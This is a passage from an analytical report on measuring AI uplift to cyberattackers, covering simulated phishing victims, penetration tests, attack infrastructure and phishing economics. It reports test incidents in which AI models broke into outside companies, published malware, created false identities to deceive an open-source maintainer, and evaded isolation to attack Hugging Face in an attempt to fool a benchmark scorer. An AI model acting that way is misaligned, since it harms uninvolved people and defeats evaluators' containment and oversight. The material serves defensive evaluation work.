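The meaning of such a score depends on the type of test. On the questionnaires about attitudes, a score of 60 means that the simulated answers were off by 0.8 standard deviations on average, which researchers usually consider a large difference. On the tests of behaviour, a simulation in which the experimental change has no effect scores 50. Under the paper's formula, a bigger effect in the right direction always raises the score, up to a ratio of 100 to one, even if it is much bigger than the effect in the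 human study. In Li and colleagues' illustration, a simulation in which 70% of people disclose something in one situation and 50% in the other scores only 54. Some set-ups scored above 95, which requires the behaviour to be at least 63 times as common in one situation as in the other. These high scores may therefore come from simulated people who overreact.

Most of Li and colleagues' 11 behaviour tests are about privacy, such as whether people disclose more on a casual-looking website. None involves phishing, so the results don't show how inaccurate a simulated click rate would be, though they are a reason to distrust simulated victims in general.

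The instructions given to simulated people can also determine the outcome of an attack. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), simulated employees can click links and open attachments, but they are instructed to stay alert to phishing. Real employees may get such a warning a week before the email and be thinking about other things when it arrives. In *ACTING* (2026), a platform for cyber ranges, simulated users respond to deceptive messages according to preset profiles, such as basic or advanced IT user. If more of the basic users fall for a message, that mainly reflects the designer's assumptions about them.

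Simulated people may also be too articulate. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students. The students all used complex language, whatever their supposed level, and didn't respond emotionally. A real accountant might click a phishing link because they are tired, rushed or flattered, and such a simulation leaves this out.

Some researchers have checked simulated victims against recordings. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes a project that compared 3,200 simulated scam conversations with 179 hours of human ones. But the humans were scam-baiters, who pretend to fall for a scam to waste the scammer's time. The comparison can show that a simulated victim talks like a person playing a victim, but real victims may talk quite differently.

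### Calibrating against volunteers

Repeating an evaluation on a small group of consenting people can show how far results from an invented population carry over to real people. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) offers a model for this step. The researchers randomly selected 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, asked for their consent by email, and had AI systems compile profiles of them. People then checked every fact in the profiles.

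To calibrate a synthetic population, a tester could invent a counterpart for each of 30 volunteers, with about as many public traces, and run the same model on both groups. Suppose that 12% of the facts the model reports about the volunteers are wrong, but only 3% of those about the invented people. The invented people are then too easy to research, so the tester adds outdated pages and namesakes until the two error rates are close. The tester should then check the result on new volunteers, because the changes might fit only the original 30. Even if the rates never match, the population can still be useful for comparing models if tests on it rank them in the same order as tests on the volunteers.

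Researchers have used real behaviour to improve simulated users in cyber ranges. Lamp and colleagues looked at what made their simulated user recognisable and then had it stop for an hour after a random number of tasks. Its scores rose on all three versions of the classifier. Part of the gain may come from fitting the user to the classifier, since they used the same classifier to find the change and to measure its effect. *D2U* describes a more direct approach, training the simulation on recordings of which applications real people used and in what order.

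Thirty volunteers are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If a model profiles the wrong person 4% of the time, there is about a 29% chance that it makes no such mistake in a group of 30. First authors at a computer science conference are also unusually easy to research, so calibrating against them would be of little use for a target like Harrow's accountant. A group drawn from several occupations would be better, though the people with the least public information may be the least willing to take part.

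Calibration is easier for reconnaissance than for deception. A volunteer who knows about the study still has the same job listings and conference photos online unless she edits or removes them, but her response to a deceptive email is much more likely to change. For this reason, Francia and colleagues didn't treat their participants' answers as click rates. To calibrate a simulated victim, a tester would need volunteers who have agreed that they may be misled but don't know when or how.

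## Tests that reached live systems

Evaluators have also let AI agents attack real organisations' computers with the owners' permission. In 2026, several evaluators discovered that agents had attacked outsiders' systems during tests meant to stay inside an exercise. The authorised tests give cleaner measurements, but the accidents are better evidence about target selection because no person had chosen the victims.

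### With the owner's permission

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals, six existing AI agents and their own agent, ARTEMIS, look for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university. The university limited the test to 12 blocks of network addresses with about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS received the list of blocks, a student-level account, a machine to work from and an instruction not to touch any other address.

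Within that boundary, ARTEMIS had to find out for itself which addresses had a machine behind them, what each machine ran and which ones deserved a closer look. This is active reconnaissance on a much larger scale than in a capture-the-flag challenge. But ARTEMIS never had to work out whether a machine belonged to the university. The rules also banned phishing and other deception, so it had little reason to research the staff.

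The better of two versions of ARTEMIS reported 11 flaws, nine of them valid, and came second overall. The professional who came first had done a lot of reconnaissance on the university's public systems before receiving a machine to work from. This suggests that reconnaissance is worth the time, though the evidence is from only one person.

The weaker agents mostly reported flaws that a scan reveals by itself, and one stalled early in reconnaissance and found nothing. ARTEMIS started another agent to investigate whenever a scan turned up something interesting, whereas one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

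Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints, at five levels of detail, about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With the most detailed hints, it found three or four of them (the paper's text and table disagree). When told only which machine to examine, it found one or none. ARTEMIS could exploit these flaws but tended to overlook them, probably because it found something minor on the same machine, reported that and moved on. This is weak evidence about current agents, since there was only one attempt per flaw at each hint level and the models date from 2025.

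No agent left the scope. A researcher watched every session live and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. This much supervision is feasible for a handful of sessions, but not for the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had to check in July 2026.

Bug bounty programmes give agents more choice of targets, because many companies publish a scope, or list of systems that outsiders may attack, and pay for the flaws they report. In mid-2025, an AI agent from the security company XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. XBOW reported nearly 1,060 submissions, which its staff reviewed before sending. By its own account, the company built separate software to turn the published scopes into lists of systems and score them, so that the agent could start with the most promising. XBOW's engineers therefore decided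 what counted as a promising target, within the limits the owners had set.

The ranking rewards accepted reports and doesn't show how many systems the agent tried without success, so it is poor evidence of how well target selection worked. XBOW's tool is also closed-source, as Lin and colleagues note. Bounty hunters want systems with flaws that nobody has reported yet, while the group that attacks Harrow Pumps also needs a victim that can pay.

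### How strangers' systems came within reach

A model can attack a stranger's system during a test only if it can reach that system and then treats it as a target. The organisations involved have explained how models could reach strangers' systems much better than why the models treated them as targets.

Three sets of tests are fairly well documented. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests run with Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a company that builds test environments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one of its own tests in its *Incident Report*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

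| Tests by | Why the models could reach the internet | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Misconfiguration | 6 of 141,006 runs, three organisations breached |
| AISI | AISI allowed it | 10 of 122 runs, 19 unsanctioned actions |
| OpenAI | Agents got around the controls | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |

The rates aren't comparable because AISI gave every run open internet access and counted actions outside the scope whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. The model also made a large difference in AISI's test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

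According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular. IBM, relaying a Reuters report, says a misconfiguration gave a Meta model unintended internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in an outside service. EDRM (2026) puts the Meta case in the same category as Anthropic's, with a caveat about the sourcing. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) says Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in a test by Irregular in May, which Google has confirmed.

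Internet access explains how these models could reach the victims, but not why they attacked those victims. The models may have mistaken them for part of the exercise or known they were unrelated to it, and these accounts don't show which. The total number of incidents is also unknown. The Record points out that Irregular didn't give a total when it published its own findings.

### Mistaken identity

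Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. If that had been true, any machine that responded would have been part of the exercise.

For one test, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. At first, the model treated the real company as the invented one. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued. Anthropic attributes this to an assumption that the real system was part of the challenge, but reports such reasoning in only two of the runs, leaving the other two unexplained.

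In another test, Mythos 5 attacked real systems that nobody had picked as targets. It published malicious software in a real public registry, expecting the test's invented company to install it. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not encountered before, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that publishing the software would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

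An unreleased Anthropic model came closer to selecting a target. When it couldn't reach the invented company, it scanned about 9,000 other targets, which it assumed were all simulated, and broke into one company's application. It didn't find that company through a shared name. Anthropic doesn't explain how the model arrived at the 9,000 targets, or whether it compared them beyond looking for one with weak defences. The model stopped after noticing that the machine it had broken into had no connection to the exercise.

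Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better to signs that a target is real, but three incidents in three different scenarios are too few to tell.

A reserved web address, like the email endings Selvam and Ghosh used, could have prevented the mix-up over the company's name. It would have revealed little to the model, because the prompt already described the target as invented.

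### Targets the agents chose

AISI gave its agents internet access to make conditions realistic and to let them download tools. The task was to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

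This agent did much of what ordinary tests leave out. Without being instructed to, it picked a real project as its target, gathered information about real people and set up accounts to deceive them. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real, so it is still unclear whether the agent knowingly chose to deceive real people. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's agents. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a message board. On 9 July, one agent came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and sought access to it. The next day, another agent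 found working credentials for the site. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the message board had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that these agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF."

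The sources disagree somewhat about why the agents carried out the attack. OpenAI describes their search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation is more specific and is based on about 1,300 transcripts, but its staff had only six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR warns that this model's summaries may have been too charitable.

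Of the about 700 agents that took part, a few found Hugging Face, and the others joined a project already under way, often because they expected it to help their peers. The episode is therefore closer to one instance of target selection than to 700 separate ones.

Breaking into Hugging Face was also a poor decision, because the agents based it on false information. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also run the software that the benchmark asks agents to attack. Others looked for a connection and found none.

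Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This fits METR's account of agents searching for information, but Hugging Face still lost credentials and private data.

In most of these cases, the agent had failed to solve the task in the intended way. Opus 4.7 and the unreleased Anthropic model couldn't reach their invented targets. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. At OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. When the target was missing or impossible to break into, some models chose their own. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the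 task as intended.

### Realism and containment

Running a reconnaissance test on the open internet makes it realistic but puts people who don't know about the test at risk. A closed network protects them, but even one that contains a copy of part of the web removes much of the searching that the test is meant to measure.

None of the 2026 tests took this risk to measure reconnaissance. Anthropic hadn't intended to allow any internet access, and OpenAI had meant to allow only software downloads. AISI did want realism, but it scored the agents on a simulated network. The tests exposed strangers to attack without producing any scores for reconnaissance or target selection.

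The transcripts are still some of the most realistic evidence on these phases. During Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 got a real email address and a registry account after failing to obtain a phone number. But nobody can score this behaviour properly, because there is no ground truth about which of the 9,000 scanned targets was the best choice, and an evaluator couldn't repeat the scan on purpose without the owners' permission or a legal argument for doing without it.

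Stating a clear scope in the prompt is an easy precaution. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. AISI hadn't told its agents not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people. ARTEMIS had a written scope and stayed within it, though people were watching and its models were older. Written rules should help most when an agent might mistake a real system for its test target. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were told to use only the intended flaw and went to great lengths to get around that rule.

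Another option is to let the model read approved websites and block everything else, which would allow passive reconnaissance. But the block is hard to enforce. OpenAI's agents used a service for installing software to gain general internet access, so even limited access needs testing against the model that will use it.

A tester could also keep some of the instructions and software that surround a model in normal use. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the standard ChatGPT set-up. Keeping them would make tests safer, but it could hide what a model can do for an attacker with a different set-up.

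### What evaluators changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It has promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside testing companies. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training. Better monitoring is necessary, since neither of the two victims Anthropic had made contact with by the time of its report had noticed the break-in.

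The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, more monitoring of the company's models' reasoning, regular automated security testing and a centralised process for responding to incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

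AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges. It says all its other evaluations already had them. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, as well as checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These checks are inexpensive and address a problem that both AISI and OpenAI had.

AISI will also require a justification for internet access, which its cyber ranges used to allow by default. A reconnaissance test would have a stronger justification than most, because searching the open web is part of the skill it measures. That reason supports letting an agent read public pages much more strongly than it supports letting the agent send messages, create accounts or probe strangers' machines.

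## Evidence on domains, servers and other attack infrastructure

Deploying the fake supplier's domain, its web page and the command server against Harrow Pumps takes four kinds of work, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Part | In the attack on Harrow | Success depends on | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding what the attack needs, and when | Whether anything is missing | Written exercises |
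| Building | Making the supplier's page and the server software | Whether they run and look right | Tests in closed laboratories |
| Acquiring | Buying the domain and renting the server | Whether companies accept the payment and identity | Registration records |
| Upkeep | Replacing whatever defenders block | How fast defenders find it | Blocklists and takedown records |

A laboratory can safely test planning and building attack infrastructure because nothing has to leave its own machines. Acquiring and maintaining it depends on how registrars, hosting companies and defenders react, which a laboratory can't observe without involving them.

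### Copying a website

Planning is easy to test. A tester describes an attack, asks the model what it would need, and has experts check the list for gaps. But a model that writes a perfect list could still be unable to obtain anything on it.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) asked 40 models to build a working copy of a real website from a screenshot, with an innocent explanation for the request. The researchers used five versions of the prompt and collected 200 sets of code. They counted a site as a success if it ran without errors on their own computer, then compared a screenshot of each working site with the original, pixel by pixel.

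At least nine models produced a working site on all five attempts, and at least 16 never did. These are some of the results:

| Model | Working sites | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 2 of 5 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 96% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 5 of 5 | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 of 5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 of 5 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | No site to compare |

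Malloy and Tegawende's similarity scale is relative, with the closest copy set to 100% and the least close to 0%. GPT-5-Codex's copies therefore weren't necessarily perfect, and a site that scored 18% might still fool somebody. Comparing pixels is also a poor way to measure whether a site would fool a person, and no people judged the sites. Moving the whole page down slightly would lower the score, though few people would notice. A misspelt supplier's name would barely affect the score but might alert Harrow's accountant at once.

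The failures had several causes. Malloy and Tegawende report that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 recognised the request as dangerous and stopped, although another passage of the paper says no model refused. Other models wrote usable code but struggled with the programming tool. Many of their sites needed only small repairs, which the researchers didn't make because they wanted to imitate a user who can't program. A criminal with modest skills would therefore have produced more working sites, and newer models would probably do better. The reported model fees were all under $2.

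Tests in a closed network could cover servers in the same way. The model would set up a command server, and the tester would check whether practice machines receive a harmless instruction from it and whether the server recovers after a restart. This would partly address Zhuo and colleagues' criticism that benchmarks omit command and control.

### What domains cost

Attackers can register domains cheaply. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study coordinated by ICANN, examined 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing and that appeared on phishing lists between August 2023 and January 2024. The advertised prices ranged from $0.78 to $69, and nearly half were $2 or less.

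Criminals also buy many domains. In *Submission of Interisle research report*, Rose and Aaron (2026), who work for the consulting firm Interisle, counted 85 million new domains in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. By May 2026, 8.5 million of these (10%) were on blocklists, which browsers and email providers use to protect people from dangerous domains. Rose and Aaron project that the true share of dangerous domains is about 20%, because some will be listed later and others never will. They also infer that most criminals pay with real money, since registrars would otherwise cancel far more orders for refunds. They suggest further study of how these payments pass fraud checks.

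Attackers register most of their domains in bulk. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that security scanners had flagged and that were first seen between January and May 2026. They judged that attackers had created 89% of these and taken over the rest. Of the domains attackers created, 78% were in batches of five or more from one registrar on one day. Rose and Aaron found that 88% of 2025's blocklisted domains were in batches, which they defined as at least ten domains with no more than ten minutes between purchases. Both definitions can group unrelated criminals who use the same busy registrar. However, coincidence is hard to accept as an explanation for Rose and Aaron's largest batch, which had 10,848 domains with meaningless names, bought over about five hours at roughly 34 a minute.

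These figures describe mass fraud much better than targeted attacks. The domain for the attack on Harrow would hardly show up in them, because Mashood and Nabeel looked for names taken from the 10,000 most popular domains, and a pump supplier's wouldn't be among them. A domain that only one accountant ever sees may also never be added to a blocklist. Even for famous brands the count is rough. Mashood and Nabeel attribute 5,900 domains to Logitech because the names contain "logi", but "login" starts with the same letters.

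### How long domains last

A domain's working life is hard to establish because researchers measure it between different start and end points. Mashood and Nabeel measured the time from registration to first detection and found a median of 60 days, with 30% of the domains detected within a week. However, a domain may sit unused for most of that time or continue to work after detection.

Nosyk and colleagues instead measured the time from blocklisting to suspension, when the domain stops working for everyone. This took 61 minutes on average. It took 70 minutes for the 768 domains that the team itself reported to registrars, so the extra reports made no visible difference. But the study included only domains that were suspended within a month. Rose and Aaron followed all the blocklisted domains under three domain endings and found that registrars and registries (the organisations that run the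 endings) had removed only 7%, 9% and 16% of them. They had picked two of the three endings for unusual growth, so those two may be worse than average. Most likely, some domains disappear within hours of being listed and many others stay up until their registration expires, though by then many browsers and email providers will be blocking them.

Blocklists also miss most of the shortest-lived domains. *DarkDNS* (2024) identified 42,358 very short-lived domains, which two large registrars said were mostly malicious. Blocklists flagged 5% of them, and 94% of those were flagged only after they had been deleted. Blocklists also miss many domains used in long-running operations. In 2025, the FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains linked to FUNNULL, a company under US sanctions that supplies infrastructure to criminals. Only 57% of them appeared on the blocklists that Rose and Aaron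 monitor.

### Whether the data can reveal AI

None of these studies tests for the use of AI, and registration records alone couldn't show it. A record gives the domain's name, registrar and date, and it looks the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent registered the domain.

Buying domains in bulk is also much older than today's models. Nosyk and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found 80% of spam domains were registered in groups. That is close to Mashood and Nabeel's 78% for 2026, though the definitions differ.

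A rise in the figures would also be poor evidence of AI use. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) reports that the number of domains used in phishing rose 38% in a year and that 37% of those domains were bought in bulk. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies* puts the previous year's share at 27%. AI might have contributed to both increases, but so might discounts, better detection or one very active group. FUNNULL alone seems to have registered at least 100,000 of the 132,000 domains under one top-level domain. To attribute a change to AI, an investigator needs evidence of how the attackers worked, such as an AI company's logs or the contents of servers found in real campaigns.

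### Identity checks

Acquisition is the only part of infrastructure work where a company can ask who the customer is before the infrastructure is used. ICANN's contracts require registrars to collect accurate contact details but allow them 15 days after registration to verify the information. Nearly a third of the attackers' domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data were detected within half that time. Nosyk and colleagues found that 26 of 31 registrars sent a confirmation email to new account holders, but only six checked that a phone number worked.

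In the same study, verifying contact details before purchase was associated with 70% fewer malicious domains, and letting software open accounts or order domains was associated with about five times as many. These correlations don't account for how many domains a registrar sells in total, so registrars that accept orders from software may have more malicious domains simply because they are bigger. A separate analysis comparing malicious domains with legitimate ones found a smaller effect. Restrictions on who may register, including identity requirements, lowered the odds that a domain was malicious by 19%.

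Criminals can also switch to a different domain ending. When China's registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, spammers moved to other domain endings, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues cite.

When someone reports a domain for abuse, the registrar need only assess that domain, so an attacker with 100 domains may lose them one at a time. Rose and Aaron found about 40,900 domains that appeared to belong with blocklisted ones under the same three endings, and none had been suspended. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a draft from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic endings, would require a registrar that finds one abusive domain to check related ones, but only those registered through it. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025) identifies new customers' access to automated ordering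 as another gap. A second set of rules would address this, but work on them hasn't started.

The European Union has gone further with NIS2, a cybersecurity directive from 2022. Article 28 requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data and verify it, as Moynihan explains in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2*. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer domains there. SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, complains in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* that Article 28 doesn't specify who must verify the data, what they must verify or how. One country may accept a reply to an email while another requires several proofs of identity, and Moynihan warns that companies will shop around for the easiest rules.

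Germany's NIS2 law took effect in December 2025, and Austria's takes effect on 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*. The German registry now runs a risk assessment on every new registration, according to IP Twins' *NIS2 for domain name managers* (2026). webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026) reports that the hosting company Hetzner has also arranged identity checks for new customers. It is too early to know whether these laws and checks have reduced abuse.

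Such identity checks could hinder an AI agent working alone more than they hinder a person, because an agent has no passport or bank account. Still, Mythos 5 opened accounts without a phone number in Anthropic's test. A criminal who uses an agent can also handle the identity check himself and leave the rest to the agent.

### Cheap to buy, tedious to replace

One view is that AI changes little about attack infrastructure, so testers should spend their time on other parts of an attack. If a domain costs $2, AI can save attackers little money, and one economic model of phishing puts the cost at one cent. Bulk buyers already have scripts, and groups without them can pay a supplier like FUNNULL.

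The price of a domain does not include the work of maintaining it. Someone has to notice that a domain has stopped working, buy another, move the page and update the messages that point to it. Buying in bulk helps because an attacker who loses one domain can continue with the others, as *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) points out, but someone still has to manage the changeover.

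Suppose a group keeps 20 domains in use and each lasts five days. It needs 1,460 replacements a year, which cost $2,920 at $2 each. If every replacement takes 15 minutes of work at $30 an hour, the labour costs $10,950, nearly four times as much as the domains. With a script that cuts the work to one minute, the labour falls to $730. An AI agent could save this group about $10,000 a year if it has no script, and very little if it has one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

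The case for a large effect is therefore weak for the groups behind most of the domains in these studies, since they automated long ago. It is stronger for small groups that can't write or maintain a script, and for tasks that scripts handle badly, such as answering a registrar's question or giving each fake company its own believable website. The group attacking Harrow needs only a few domains, so AI would save it little work on replacing them and perhaps more on building the supplier's page. The disagreement depends on how many hours attackers spend on upkeep, which none of these studies measured.

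### A test with simulated companies

A safe test could measure those hours by simulating the outside companies. The design below is a proposal and doesn't describe an existing test.

Everything would run on a closed network with three simulated services. A registrar would sell invented domain names for play money and check each buyer against a register of invented people. A name service would point those names only to machines on the network. A blocklist would block domains from time to time. The model would get a budget, a few invented identities and the task of keeping a harmless page reachable by simulated visitors for 90 simulated days.

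The test should add domains to its blocklist at random. The model could then do well only by quickly noticing that it had lost a domain and replacing it, and neither the model nor a reader of the results would learn how to avoid detection. The test therefore couldn't show whether an AI's domains would last longer than a person's. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on operational security doesn't show this either, because getting past detection software in a practice environment is a different task from keeping a domain off a blocklist for weeks.

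The tester would record how much of the time the page was reachable, how much play money the model spent and how many hours of human help it needed. A simple script and a skilled person should attempt the same task. If the script and the model both keep the page up 95% of the time, but the script needs ten hours of human help and the model needs two, the model has saved eight hours. The registrar should also cause some surprises, such as a changed order form or an unexpected question about the customer's business. If the model does better than the script only in runs with surprises, its advantage is in handling them, and how much it would save a real group depends on how often surprises occur.

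Existing studies could supply realistic prices and suspension times, but not the rate at which registrars refuse orders, because a refused order never becomes a domain that researchers can count. Registrars know that rate, and without their figures a tester would have to try several values and report how much the results change.

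## Economic models of scale and target choice

An attacker pays for research and preparation on every potential target, but pays for later steps only on the targets that reach them. Suppose a group researches 1,000 companies, breaks into 50 and collects money from five. If AI cuts the cost of research by $10 per company, the group saves $10,000, whereas cutting the cost of collection by $10 per victim saves only $50. This is the main economic argument that automation matters most before the break-in. The argument can fail if research was never a large part of the cost, or if a later step limits the number of victims.

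### How cheap an attempt has to be

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, worked out when it pays to attack everyone. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, divides a population into viable targets, who yield a profit when attacked, and others, who yield nothing. An attacker who can't tell them apart makes money on average only if

share of viable targets > cost per attempt ÷ gain per success.

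(Herley writes the right-hand side as C/(G + C). His G is the gain after subtracting the cost of the attempt, so G + C is the full amount the attacker gets.)

With invented figures of $20 per attempt and $2,000 per success, attacking a population is profitable only if more than 1% of its people are viable targets. If 100 people in a population of 10,000 are viable, the attacker spends $200,000 and gets $200,000 back. If the cost per attempt falls to $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one person in 10,000. Any population in which between 0.01% and 1% of people are viable then becomes worth attacking, although the attack is no more likely to work on any one person.

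*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a typical year despite careless habits. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally be able to get into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

AI weakens this protection. Heiding's team needed 23 minutes to research each person by hand, a rate at which a million people would take about 390,000 hours. In the same study, AI research and an email cost four cents per person, or $40,000 for a million people. Research at that price no longer rules the attack out, though four cents' worth of searching might not find the dog's name, and the names might open too few accounts to cover even the $40,000.

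Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Spam is scalable, but spear phishing based on research about the victim isn't, because each target takes separate effort. Strictly, such spear phishing is still not scalable with AI, since a million profiles cost a million times as much as one. But the distinction mattered because the effort was human and expensive, and four cents per profile is closer to the cost of spam than to that of half an hour of skilled work.

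Cheap attempts also help attackers with little money. Herley gives the example of an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. He can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first victim. If that happens, he can't tell whether he was unlucky or his plan was bad. At $0.20 per attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, and he can expect about 50 victims.

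### Choosing better victims

Better target selection raises the share of viable targets among those attacked, but does not change the cost of each attempt.

Suppose 0.5% of a population of 10,000, or 50 people, are viable. A model screens everyone at ten cents each and shortlists 1,000 people, of whom 30 (3%) are viable. A success is again worth $2,000.

| Whom the attacker attacks | Profit at $20 per attempt | Profit at $0.20 per attempt |
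|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | −$100,000 | $98,000 |
| The shortlist of 1,000 | $39,000 | $58,800 |

Screening turns a large loss into a profit when each attempt costs $20, but it leaves the attacker worse off at $0.20, because it saves less than $2,000 on attempts and misses 20 viable targets. Target selection is therefore most valuable when the rest of the attack is still expensive. If AI made every step nearly free, attackers would have little reason to select targets except to avoid attention.

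Small improvements in sorting can have large effects when viable targets are rare. Herley measures an attacker's skill by how often he would rank a randomly chosen viable target above a randomly chosen other person. He then calculates what share of the viable targets the attacker should go after to earn the most. If one person in 1,000 is viable and a success gains ten times the cost of an attempt, the results are:

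| Ranks a random pair correctly | Share of viable targets worth attacking |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.2% |
| 95% | 20.6% |
| 99% | 59.4% |

In a population of a million with 1,000 viable targets, an attacker who is right 90% of the time finds about 52 of them, while one who is right 99% of the time finds about 594. The less accurate attacker leaves the rest alone because reaching them would mean attacking too many worthless targets. The figures depend on Herley's assumption that the attacker's scores for viable and worthless targets each follow a bell curve, but better sorting would help under other assumptions too.

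This level of accuracy is hard to reach. Herley's later paper gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker must find signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites mammograms, which flag 94% of women with cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of only about 14.

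An attacker also needs many examples of viable targets to learn to recognise them. If viable targets are rare, he must attack a great many people to find any, which isn't profitable until he can recognise them. A language model might partly avoid this problem by using general knowledge, such as which kinds of business lose the most when their computers stop working. Nobody seems to have tested how accurate its judgements would be. Herley assumes that collecting signs of viability costs little compared with attacking. That was doubtful when a person had to read about every candidate, but it is much more reasonable with AI.

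"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" (Herley, 2012) argues that scammers tell a ridiculous story so that the most gullible people select themselves. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% mention Nigeria, although the country is notorious for such scams. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. The story saves the scammer time by putting off people who would have become suspicious later. If AI can handle the correspondence cheaply, the scammer can afford to answer more people who will never pay, and he has less reason to tell a ridiculous story.

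### A profit model for phishing

Heiding and colleagues used their experiment on 101 volunteers to estimate what an hour of phishing earns. Their calculation comes to

profit per hour = (click rate × share of clicks that pay × payoff − fixed cost) ÷ hours per target − hourly wage.

The wage is what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job. The paper's cost formula has a minus sign instead of a plus sign between the fixed cost and wages, but its published results fit the version here.

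The click rates come from the experiment, and the payoff of $136 per success is an industry estimate. The team assumed that 2.35% of clicks pay, which is the median conversion rate in legitimate marketing. The fixed cost is one cent per email for web domains, plus four cents for AI if the attacker uses it.

| | Human expert | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% |
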